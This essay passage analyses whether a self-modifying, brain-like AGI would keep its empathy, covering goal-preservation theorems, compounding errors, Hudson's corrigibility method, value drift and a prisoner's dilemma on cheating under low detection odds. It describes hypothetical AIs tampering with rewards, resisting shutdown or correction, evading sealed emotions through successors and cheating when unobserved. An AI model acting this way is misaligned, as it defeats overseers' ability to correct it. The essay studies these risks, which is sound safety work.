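Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then, so a different function may score every step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout, but it predicts that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever edits it makes. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it predicts that an edited version of itself will behave as edited. In the worked example, they would score the choice like this:

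| Agent | Values used to score the future | Behaviour it predicts | Keep empathy | Delete empathy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its successor's | Its own or its successor's | 30 | 48 | Deletes |
| Ignorant | Its own | Its own | 30 | 30 | Could do either |
| Realistic | Its own | Its successor's | 30 | 21 | Keeps |

In the model no step can score above 1, and Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than install a utility function that always returns 1. Afterwards the agent might not mind being shut down, or it might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it very hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no reason to change itself, but it predicts no harm from any edit, so it may wreck itself by accident.

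For the realistic agent, they prove that if it starts with the best possible policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions, as measured by the original utility function. When an agent with an optimal policy considers a successor that would choose badly in some situation, it rejects that successor. This is because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the successor has a lower expected score than one that would choose well. The agent's next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code.

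Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since they define the agent as maximising the same measure they use to judge it. They also note that the theorem does not rule out the agent manipulating what it observes. A realistic chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might change the chess program to report wins. Likewise, an AGI that scored the world by the faces on its cameras could keep all its values and point the cameras at happy people.

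Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that this argument misunderstands rationality. They accept that preserving a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that rationality requires the agent to preserve it. In their view, an agent that abandons a goal is at no point irrational. It pursues the goal while it has it, and ignoring the goal afterward is not irrational because the goal is no longer its own.

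They may be right about rationality, but to predict what an AGI will do, we need to know how it makes decisions, whether or not philosophers would call those decisions rational. Before deciding whether to delete its empathy, a realistic agent scores the deletion by its current values and gets 21. It keeps its empathy because that option scores higher. The objection does undermine the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent AGI would be a realistic agent and so would protect its goals.

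### Whether a brain-like AGI would meet the conditions

In their 2018 literature review, Everitt and colleagues restate the theorem's conditions as three assumptions. The agent must plan with a model of the world and judge the future by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how an edit will change its behaviour. And its reward function must not reward self-modification.

Some learning programs fail the first condition because they learn only which actions have been rewarded, without modelling what those actions lead to. A brain-like AGI would plan with a model, so it would meet that part of the condition. It is less clear which values it would use, though Byrnes's example of the person who loves the moon suggests it would use its current ones. But a brain-like AGI also receives reward as a signal, and it might come to want the signal itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose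 Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent which takes reward maximisation seriously would see that it could get the maximum reward at every step, even when it had no human request to satisfy, just by changing the memory location where its reward is stored.

Omohundro thinks that whether an agent tampers with its own measure of success depends on how its designers word the goal. A chess robot that wants to maximize its recorded wins will alter the record, whereas one that wants to win games will play chess. A brain-like AGI would learn its goals instead of having designers word them, and it might learn both kinds. People seem to have both. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, however contented it left them. Yet a couple deciding whether to have a child may well count the love they expect to feel for it, and so judge the future partly by values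 they don't have yet. Some of a brain-like AGI's desires would probably lead it to judge the future by its current values, and others would not.

The second condition, foresight, may be hard to meet even for a system that can read its own code, because most of what a brain-like AGI knows and wants would consist of unlabelled learned patterns, which an edit may affect slowly. If an AGI deleted its distress code, its desire to help people might take months to fade, so after watching itself for a week it could wrongly conclude that the edit was harmless. The effects of ordinary learning are even harder to foresee because the AGI never considers it as an edit. If it handled abusive complaints every day, it might gradually stop caring about the people who made them, without ever having compared this outcome with the alternatives and chosen it.

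The third condition conflicts with Byrnes's plan. Everitt and colleagues' proof relies on utility functions that take no account of self-modification, and Omohundro set aside utility functions that refer to themselves, calling them obscure and probably not something we would want to design. But Approval Reward is supposed to make an AGI care about what kind of agent it is. An AGI proud of its compassion would have a reason to keep it beyond what it does for people, but one that admired calm and efficient surgeons might instead be proud of removing its distress.

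So a brain-like AGI would not clearly satisfy any of the three conditions. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is still useful to the AGI's designers because it identifies three things they would have to get right or replace.

### Which mistakes get worse

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always finds the best action, which no real system does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of perfection in one of four ways: they choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have slightly wrong values, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. For each flaw, the researchers calculated how much value the agent could lose in the worst case.

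They found that only imperfect choice of actions gets worse through self-modification. If the agent's choices at the start cost it at most ε by its own reckoning, then the most it can expect to lose from step t onwards is

ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit starts at 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 10. It grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches 10 after about 66 steps, when the agent could be achieving nothing it originally valued. An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly, taking over 900 steps with γ = 0.99.

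The losses grow because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a loss 22 steps from now seems about a tenth as bad as the same loss today. A choice that will lose 0.1 at that point looks like a mistake of 0.01 today, which is small enough for this agent to make. If the agent could not modify itself, it would still have its original policy at that later step and would again lose no more than 0.01. But its early mistake may have been to install a careless successor, which then makes the later choices and can lose the full 0.1.

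Errors in an agent's values do not compound in this way. An otherwise perfect agent whose utility function is off by at most ε at every step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself. With the same numbers, that is 0.2 out of 10. The loss from wrong beliefs can be larger, up to about 1.65 out of 10, but it doesn't grow either. These agents make no edit they judge harmful, so they protect values that are nearly right.

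That is reassuring only if the AGI's values are nearly right in every situation. They might match ours closely while it worked in an office but diverge widely once it had more power than any government. In that case ε would be large from the start, and a perfect optimiser would remain badly wrong.

Tětek and colleagues show that a small error in choosing actions is enough to remove the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues proved, but they do not forecast what an AGI would do. They stress that they calculated worst cases and that not every imperfect agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human operator can correct it.

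Small risks can also add up even if no single mistake gets worse. Suppose that each revision has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful error, independently of the others. The chance of making 100 revisions without such an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An AGI that revised itself every day would make 100 revisions in a little over three months. If someone outside the system caught and reversed nine out of ten errors, the chance that no harmful errors remained would rise to about 90%.

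But the AGI might not want the help. Suppose its fortieth revision accidentally lowers w, the weight it puts on human welfare, from 5 to 1.5. Under the new weight, keeping its empathy scores 16 and deleting it scores 17.5. A perfectly realistic agent would therefore delete its empathy, and would then protect its new values as carefully as it had protected the old ones.

### Checking each revision

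An AGI could try to prevent such accidents by testing every revision before adopting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that uses a copy of the check to test itself. The program behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. A check that uses randomness and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

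An AGI that wanted to keep its values would have no reason to write a program like that. It could also avoid every bad revision by rejecting anything doubtful, as Schmidhuber's machine does, though it would then miss many improvements. Another result from Moser and colleagues is more worrying in practice. Real checks have to finish in limited time, so they measure performance on a limited set of tests. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect search for improvements on such a set is possible, but they construct a series of revisions in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For instance, an AGI that tested its kindness on the same thousand conversations each time might become slightly kinder in those and slightly less kind in all others.

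An AGI could also keep its concern for human welfare but lose its ability to learn what human welfare is. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a program that sorts numbers into two classes using a curve, and that may make the curve more complicated whenever this seems to help. A sufficiently complicated curve can fit any finite set of examples without revealing anything about new cases. They prove that the usual guarantees of learning still hold after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on how complex the agent's models can ever become. They propose that the agent accept a change only if it clearly improves results on separate data, and that it cap complexity according to how much data there is.

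The danger for an AGI's ethics is that correction would stop working. If people corrected an AGI in 200 cases where it was callous, and its model was too flexible, it could learn 200 exceptions and be just as callous in the next case. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes this point about self-modifying agents in general, and warns that feedback can become "toothless". The mathematics assumes that examples are drawn independently from a world that does not change, so it fits moral life only loosely. But a changing world would presumably make it harder to learn from correction.

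An agent that revises itself can also change the process that selects its revisions. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that the revised process may have different preferences or looser standards for accepting the next change, so any guarantee about the old process needs checking again. The survey describes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It is still unclear how far they apply to systems built on language models over long series of revisions.

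### Flawed values get the same protection

The goal-preservation argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. *Preference Stability* compares Gandhi with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI would refuse an edit that made it stop wanting paperclips, because fewer paperclips would result, and its reasoning is as sound as Gandhi's. Everitt and colleagues accept that their realistic agent would resist its designers if they wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function.

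The same agent would also have a reason to stop learning values. If learning more about people would change its utility function, then judging by its current function, it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learned. An AGI brought up as Jilk and colleagues propose might therefore freeze its values when they were only half-formed.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some would keep the top-level goals fixed and others would let them change at a controlled pace. He favours a mixture of the two. A controlled pace would give people time to notice a change for the worse, but they would still need some way to reverse it.

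In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. In his example, an agent crossing a grid to reach a target passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button off the direct route would block all such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing to shut down is worth 10 to the agent, detouring to press the button is worth 9, and going straight there and obeying any request is worth 6. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent presses the button. If they reward obedience heavily, it goes out of its way to trigger a request.

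Hudson's solution scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse every request, then adds a small bonus for accepting requests. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and obeying is worth 10.1, and pressing the button is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It also maximizes only its score for the current action, which it receives before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by protecting its goals for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without making the agent worse at its task, provided that blocking requests always lowers the agent's score.

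Engineers might not be able to do this to a brain-like AGI. They could write the new scores into its reward function, but the AGI would still learn its own desires from those scores, and some of those desires might concern its future. Even if the method worked, the AGI would accept every authorised change, including one that deleted its empathy, so it would be only as compassionate as the people who authorise the changes.

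## Why a mind with many drives might weaken its own empathy

Each agent in the formal models has one utility function, which stays the same unless the agent edits it. People have several drives at once. A nurse may want to comfort her patients, impress her manager, learn a new procedure and go home, and the strength of each wish changes during the day. A brain-like AGI would have a similar mixture of drives, and its empathy would often interfere with the others.

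Even a brief change in a drive's strength matters, because an AGI might permanently modify itself while the change lasts. In the earlier example, the AGI deleted its empathy only if w, the weight it put on human welfare, was below 2. Suppose that w is usually 5 but falls below 2 in one hour out of every 500, perhaps when the AGI is absorbed in an urgent task. Over a year it would have about 17 such hours, and it could delete its empathy in any of them. A person who stops caring for an hour usually starts again, but the AGI would have removed the code that made it care, along with its main reason to restore that code. A waiting period before deletion would help, unless the urgent task lasted longer than the wait.

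*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes another way human motives differ from a fixed goal. When something regularly leads to a reward, people come to want it for its own sake, as they do with money. This can protect good values. Someone who helps the poor in order to please God may carry on after losing their faith, because they now care about helping. An agent whose single hard-wired goal was to please God would have no reason to continue. But people can also acquire new desires that crowd out old ones, such as a desire to collect stamps that displaces concern for hungry neighbours.

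It also weakens the argument that an agent will refuse to tamper with its own rewards. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that makes every moment ecstatic and switches off long enough for its owner to eat and sleep. Someone who judged the implant by their present goals would apparently refuse it, because they would stop pursuing those goals. But most people have learned that new pleasures tend to be worth having, and this is also one of their present values, which counts in favour of the implant.

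People also work out the consequences of only some of their decisions, because doing so is slow. Otherwise they go by how good an option feels. Herd and colleagues suggest that an AGI could choose its thoughts by feel but work out the consequences before it acted, especially before it edited itself. This would prevent some rash edits. But feelings would still influence which consequences it thought of, and an AGI tired of its own distress might not think for long about the purpose of that distress.

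### Whether kindness is a crude impulse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would revise itself according to its present preferences, whatever its makers intended. Their argument appears in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the AI's makers to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes. People who understand this still prefer raising a few children to spending all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. Similarly, an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall might understand that its makers wanted something else but keep baking them.

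Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to discard some of the human-like impulses it starts with. Their main example is curiosity, which is a rough guide to what is worth finding out. A sufficiently intelligent AI could calculate this directly, so it might delete the impulse as obsolete unless it had grown fond of being curious. They say that seeds of kindness are liable to be discarded too, but they don't work through that case, and kindness differs from curiosity in an important respect.

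Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to find things out, so an AI that deleted its curiosity would still investigate. But an AI that did not already want people's lives to go well could not reason its way into wanting it, so deleting a kind impulse could do much more damage. However, if the impulse had already produced a real wish for people to do well, the AI would use that wish to judge the deletion, and would delete the impulse only if it expected people to do about as well without it.

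The argument also depends on whether the AI values being kind for its own sake. Suppose a hospice nurse who regards compassion as part of who she is were offered a drug that would stop her feeling anything when a patient dies, and were assured that her work would be as good as before. If she valued compassion only as a reminder to be attentive, she would lose nothing by taking the drug. But she may well refuse, because she does not want to become a person who can watch a death unmoved. Approval Reward is supposed to produce this sort of attachment through pride, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weaker for a system in which Approval Reward has worked.

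The nurse's attachment to her self-image keeps her from abolishing her compassion, but not from reducing it. After a terrible month, she might accept a weaker drug that only dulled her compassion, so that she could keep working. She could even regard this as the compassionate choice.

Reflection can also extend compassion. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who at first did not care about slavery, because its victims were strangers, and later decided that it mattered. They take this as evidence that human values change in messy ways. They also know several people who trace their outlook to a single thought they had at about the age of six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought on another day. If an AI's development depended on accidents like these, nobody could predict whether a little kindness would grow or disappear. That unpredictability is a good reason to worry, but it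 doesn't show that the kindness would probably disappear.

Their colleague Max Harms is more pessimistic about giving an AI values of this kind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argued that an AI's preferences about the world, even ones we share, would become distorted as it repeatedly improved itself, and could eventually lead it to seize power. Harms would instead train an AI with the single goal of deferring to its human operators and letting them change it or shut it down. On this view empathy is a liability, because an AI that cared about people could have a reason to resist an operator who wanted to alter it. Harms admits that the plan is "extremely dangerous" and that almost nobody has tested it. The plan would also leave people with no protection from a cruel operator, whereas an empathic AI might at least object.

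### Learning for too long, or stopping too soon

An AGI's empathy could also weaken through the ordinary learning that changes its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains that this learning makes an AGI's desires increasingly match what its reward function will score highly.

This causes trouble because every reward function has flaws, and with enough experience the AGI's desires will come to fit those flaws too. If the function counts people's feedback, for example, the AGI may learn to want favourable feedback by any means, including kidnapping people's families. Byrnes compares this pressure to a river's tendency to flow into the sea.

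Suppose an AGI's sympathy depends on software that estimates people's feelings from their faces and voices. Early on, most of the people who smile at it are people it has helped, so it learns to want to help. Later it meets customers who smile out of politeness and patients who smile because they are sedated, and the software scores these smiles just as highly. The AGI's desire gradually shifts from people's welfare towards smiles, without any change to the sympathy code its programmers wrote.

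The programmers might try to prevent this by switching off updates to the AGI's desires as soon as it wanted the right things. But the AGI would have to keep learning about the world to be useful, and what it learned would change the concepts its desires were attached to. If they froze its desires when it wanted "people" to flourish, and someone later invented a way to copy minds, the AGI would have to decide whether a stored copy is a person and whether erasing one is murder. Its desire would be attached to a concept of people formed before such questions came up.

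Byrnes thinks we underestimate this problem because "flourishing" seems easy to apply to new cases. When we ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, we are largely asking whether it seems good to us, whereas an AGI without our moral feelings would have only the pattern it had learned. Human-like social drives would give it something more to consult, which is one attraction of Byrnes's plan. A commenter on his post doubts that the drives contribute that much, arguing that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and that culture and explicit reasoning later changed how people felt. If the commenter is right, an AGI that kept its original sympathy intact might still need to keep learning to become decent.

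Byrnes believes that human brains partly avoid the problem by stopping only some updates. In his account, we learn to recognise the thought of another person mainly when someone is physically present, and that learning pauses when nobody is there. Someone who cheats an absent friend and gets away with it therefore does not learn that absent friends don't matter. An AGI rewarded only for outward behaviour would learn that they don't, because each undetected offence would bring it reward.

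He once thought this pausing was part of the explanation for human decency, but he partly changes his mind in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias. Someone who fears harmless garden spiders feels alarm at the thought of one, and the alarm seems to confirm that the spider is dangerous, so the fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters. In his revised view, decency depends more on the reward responding to a belief about how someone else feels. Designers who managed to freeze an AGI's sympathy would therefore make it persistent, but it might be as misdirected as a phobia.

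### How an AGI might protect its own desires

The AGI might also protect its desires, for example by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes does with cigarettes. An AGI that had read about burnout in call centres might ask not to spend all day on abusive complaints. An AGI that cared only about cutting a hospital's costs might stay away from the wards because it expected that meeting patients would make it care about them.

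An AGI could also change its learning process directly, for instance by lowering the rate at which a desire changes. Byrnes suggests that it might build a button for pausing updates, inspecting them and cancelling any it disliked. It could then discover that a month of complaints was about to make it less patient, and reject the change. But it would first have to recognise impatience among many unlabelled numbers.

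When the AGI starts protecting itself, it also preserves whatever it happens to want at the time. Byrnes points out that these desires could depend on the order of its training, or even on the random numbers that the programmers started from. Two AGIs with the same reward function could therefore lock in different desires. For example, one might have had time to develop concern for people, while the other might have spent its first months on accounting and locked in a desire for orderly records.

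Byrnes expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default. He imagines a man several years into a successful project to prevent nuclear war. The man turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because taking it would make him abandon the project. Any agent with strong desires about the distant future has a similar reason to refuse changes to its desires, and Byrnes argues that an agent without desires of that kind would be too ineffective to count as an AGI.

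Byrnes thinks an AGI would resist changes to its desires by default, but not inevitably. Its other desires may lead it to accept a change or seek one. People fear brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many of us are glad our desires have changed over the decades and call it getting wiser. Cynics could answer that we approve of these changes only because we could not have stopped them, and Byrnes concedes they may be right. An AGI might also try to prevent a change and fail.

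This default probably protects empathy less well than it protects ambition. The man's project will fail if he loses interest, so he has a strong reason to guard that interest. A wish to comfort the person crying in front of you can be satisfied this afternoon, so it gives you little reason to care what you will want in ten years. An AGI with a twenty-year engineering project and a habit of comforting people might carefully protect its commitment to the project and let the habit go. The risk would be smaller if its sympathy had also produced long-term aims, such as a future in which fewer people suffer. But those are the aims that Byrnes worries could lead to forced bliss.

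### The value drift dilemma

Byrnes calls the conflict between leaving an AGI's values open and locking them in "the value drift dilemma". It arises even for a belief as basic as "torture is bad". He reports going in circles, rejecting one plan because values could drift and the next because it was too rigid. He eventually decided that the dilemma was a fact of life, which humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. On balance he leans towards leaving values open, as human societies already do, and trusting the AGI to use its foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

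He would also have the first such AGI think about the future and advise people, rather than immediately transform the world. This would postpone some of the upheavals that might unsettle its values, but not all, because the AGI could overturn its own concepts just by doing philosophy.

In a footnote, Byrnes considers whether an AGI might undo all this by modifying itself or building successors. He thinks his proposed designs "would be reflectively stable, if they work at all", but adds that he may be missing something and has not thought about it very carefully.

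His guess is reasonable for an AGI that already cares about people, takes pride in doing so and can predict how an edit will change it, but those are large assumptions. Foresight helps an AGI preserve whatever it finds important, so if its concern for people has already faded somewhat, it will preserve that weaker concern.

### Gandhi and the small pills

A far-sighted agent would refuse an edit that destroyed its values all at once, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him a murderer. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) describes how a series of smaller offers might persuade him instead. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his original reluctance, he still won't kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. So he takes the pill, and then receives the same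 offer again.

Suppose Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% but no further. Five pills take him there and earn him $5 million. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism, and he would be comfortable at 90%. If every later Gandhi is willing to lose another five points, then after twenty rounds of five pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to murder. This result would have horrified the original Gandhi, even though each decision was acceptable to the Gandhi who made it.

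The AGI with the weight w could go the same way. Say that each of its revisions lowers w by 0.1 and frees a little more time for its tasks. After 31 revisions w has fallen from 5 to 1.9, and the AGI is willing to delete what remains of its empathy. Yet through the first 29, anyone who tested it by offering it the deletion would have seen it refuse, so a test of this kind would have given almost no warning. An agent that could foresee the whole series would stop in time. The danger is to an agent that judges each revision separately, as people often do when they decide to play one more turn of a computer game at midnight. (Alexander gives this example from his own experience, and says that it can end at sunrise.)

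Gandhi could avoid the danger by refusing even the first pill, but he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he set a limit in advance, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If Gandhi didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend to destroy if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a "Schelling fence", after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as special because they need a line somewhere.

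The remedy can work because the fence has to restrain only the 95% Gandhi, who is still very nearly a pacifist. It would be much less reliable if Gandhi waited until 50% to build it. An AGI could similarly adopt a rule, while its values are still sound, against any edit that reduces its sympathy even slightly.

Limits are harder to set on ordinary learning, because an AGI that becomes slightly more callous with every conversation never reaches a distinct stopping point like Gandhi's sixth pill. Its makers could keep a copy of the original AGI and occasionally ask it whether it approved of what the current one was doing. But the copy would not have learned what the current AGI had learned, so it might object to moral progress as well as to decay. Gandhi's remedy also relies on a friend who can carry out the threat, and an AGI much more capable than its human friends might be able to take its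 possessions back.

### Emotions that the AGI cannot edit

The designers could instead prevent the AGI from changing its moral emotions. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, proposes this for an AI that starts simple and improves itself. He argues that people are prone to greed and addiction, and that emotions they cannot edit, such as guilt and shame, usually save them. He thinks an AI should also have moral emotions strong enough to overrule its calculations, because a clever reasoner can justify nearly anything. He also suggests unbreakable rules, including one that no AI should want to be without equals.

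Waser's main evidence is Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that found ways to cheat its own scoring system until its designer sealed off part of the code. Yudkowsky had discussed the same case years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He accepted that sealing off code worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it would work in the long run.

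Yudkowsky argues that an AI with full access to its own code will eventually examine every part and ask what it is for. If programmers insert a line that makes the AI believe the sky is green, a young AI will believe it, but a mature one will notice the anomaly and correct it. But if somebody deletes a fast method for sorting lists, the AI will write it again, because it wants what the method does. Yudkowsky argues that friendliness must likewise be something the AI would put back if it were missing. Programmers who rely on prohibitions will need more prohibitions to protect the first ones, and will have reason to fear every increase in the AI's intelligence.

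Waser replies that an AI's good will is not enough either. He thinks Yudkowsky's approach would work only if the AI's main goal contained no contradictions and nobody could replace it, accidentally or maliciously. This is a fair point, and the two positions are easier to combine than either author suggests. A seal could protect an AGI from hackers, programming errors and its own temporary lapses, such as the 17 hours a year when w falls below 2. It would probably not stop a highly capable AGI that permanently wanted the emotion gone, so the AGI would need to want to keep the seal intact by the time it could break it.

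Sealing an emotion also protects it less than it seems to, because the emotion still depends on beliefs that aren't sealed. A man who has cheated his brother can't delete his guilt, but he can avoid his brother or decide that his brother deserved it. Waser himself mentions the theory that people evolved to deceive themselves so that they could cheat more successfully. An AGI's guilt code might stay unchanged while the AGI gradually learned to describe the harm it did to people as something else. Sealing those descriptions would also prevent the AGI from learning.

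The AGI could also get around the seal by building a successor, because the seal would not bind a new system. The designers could forbid successors that lack the protected emotions, but they would have to define "successor". A new AGI clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the rule should cover a program that the AGI writes to schedule hospital beds, or its advice to engineers designing the next model.

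People use this loophole without editing themselves. A landlord who could not bear to evict a family can hire an agent to do it, and then avoid hearing about it. His compassion is just as strong, but it no longer helps the family. An AGI that mainly wanted to avoid its own distress would have good reason to build a callous program to deal with the family, but one that cared about them would not, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the single pill.

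### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI", has proposed building AI that would keep caring about people. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep intelligent machines permanently subservient would not work. He said people should stop thinking of themselves as the machines' bosses and relate to them more as a child does to its mother.

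The comparison is appealing because a baby does influence someone far more capable than itself, but Hinton describes a goal that engineers would still have to work out how to reach. Byrnes is unimpressed by general calls for AGI to love humanity. He suspects that the brain produces companionate love much as it produces the effects of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, so asking for love would not make the engineering easier. Harms would presumably object to the goal itself, since a mother has strong views about what is good for her child and does not let the child change them.

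A mother's care also has features that people might not want in a superintelligence. She usually cares far more about her own children than about anyone else's, and may harm a stranger to protect them. An AGI would need to regard several billion people as its children, including those who were fighting each other. A mother also overrules her children for their own good. That is reasonable with a toddler, who will grow up and make her own decisions. But people would always be like children to a superintelligence, so it could overrule them indefinitely.

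An AGI with maternal instincts would have good reason to refuse to delete them, because the people in its care would suffer. It might be more tempted to weaken them slightly. If a mother had a dial that controlled how much her baby's crying upset her, she might turn it down a little at three in the morning, after an hour of crying with no obvious cause, so that she could sleep. She would still love the baby, and she would probably still get up in an emergency. But the baby influences her partly through a cry that she finds hard to ignore, and the next time she reached for the dial, the crying would already bother her a little less.

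## Whether good conduct depends on living among equals

If a mother turned that dial down too far, other people would soon notice. The crying would wake her partner, her own mother would ask why the baby looked thin, and in a bad enough case a court could take the child away. Most people have had outside support like this all their lives, so it is hard to tell how much of their kindness would survive without it, as an AGI's might have to.

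In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) described ethics as a social contract that had gradually moved towards human equality. He warned that intelligent machines could reverse this trend because members of society would no longer be roughly equal in intelligence. But he also pointed out that we can design a machine's motives, whereas we have to accept the competitive motives that evolution gave us. If he is right, good motives might make up for the loss of that equality.

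### Three meanings of "isolation"

An AGI could be isolated because it grew up without others, because nobody sees what it does, or because nobody is strong enough to resist it. These conditions can occur separately. A dictator grew up in a family, and guards and cameras see him every day, but nobody around him can refuse him anything. A night watchman alone in a warehouse could steal without anyone seeing, but his employer could easily fire him.

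An AGI that talked with a million people a day could still be isolated in several ways. It could have learned about people entirely from recordings, nobody might read most of its conversations, and nobody might be able to switch it off. Each problem needs a different remedy. Live conversation during training would not help an inspector see what the AGI did later, and complete records of its actions would be little use to people who could not stop it.

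Growing up alone mainly affects which motives an AGI acquires. For example, Byrnes worries that an AGI trained only on videos would learn sympathy but not the wish for approval. Being unobserved or unopposed affects what an AGI can do without being caught or stopped, whatever its motives. Either condition could reveal that its good behaviour had depended on other people, but even an AGI with no empathy might behave well as long as others were watching and able to oppose it.

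### Pitchforks and torches

Omohundro predicted that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would pursue resources the way human sociopaths do. Waser disagreed in 2008 and restated his argument in the 2014 paper that proposed uneditable moral emotions. He argues that a mind with enough foresight will realise that taking things without asking works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He cites humans as proof that intelligent creatures can learn this.

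Waser's argument is appealing in the case of an AGI that can edit itself, because it doesn't depend on empathy. An AGI that deleted its compassion would still want to predict the consequences of its actions, since almost any goal requires that. If it predicted that bad conduct would anger neighbours capable of retaliating, it would continue to behave well.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might lead to kindness: an intelligent agent might benefit from being kind, it might benefit from having a lasting kind disposition, or it might come to value people's welfare for its own sake. They argued that we should not expect any of these to work in a highly intelligent AI unless someone designs it to. Waser sums up their objection to him by asking what happens when the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten.

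LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to edit, argues that people cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in societies that punish misbehaviour. It argues that these reasons apply to an AGI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. *Benevolence* acknowledges that people who start out being kind for advantage sometimes come to value kindness itself, but describes this as unlikely in a powerful AGI, because agents tend to protect their goals.

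That last step is weaker for a brain-like AGI than for an agent with one fixed goal. Herd, Read and colleagues argued in 2018 that people come to want things for their own sake if those things regularly bring them rewards. An AGI that spent years cooperating because it had to might come to like cooperating. But if it later became strong enough to profit from cheating, it could come to like cheating through the same learning.

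Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied to a talk in which Fox used horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak. Cannon agreed that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge, but he thought Fox had overlooked the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Many people now want to protect animals that could never retaliate, but those people already had some sympathy to extend. The movement is therefore better evidence for building sympathy into an AGI than for Waser's claim that foresight is enough.

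### What cheating is worth

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the chance of getting caught and a dislike of harming people can each support cooperation. In every round, an AGI and its human partners choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, the AGI gets 3 points. If it cheats while they cooperate, it gets 5 and they get 0. If both cheat, it gets 1. In a single round, the AGI always gets more by cheating.

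Now suppose that the game continues indefinitely and that the AGI values each round at 0.9 times the one before. Its partners cooperate until they catch it cheating, then never again. If the AGI always cooperates, its total is 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. After getting caught, it can expect only 1 per round, which is worth 10 in total.

If the AGI cheats in every round and has a probability p of getting caught each time, the value V of doing so is

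V = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V], which gives V = (5 + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p).

| Chance of detection per round | Value of always cheating | Value of always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 37.6 | 30 |
| 1 in 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 24.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 14 | 30 |

The AGI gains on average by cheating when the chance of detection is below one in nine. Cheating once gains it 2, and getting caught reduces its total by 18, which is the difference between 30 and 10, discounted by one round. If p is the chance of detection, the expected loss is 18p, which is less than 2 when p is below 1/9.

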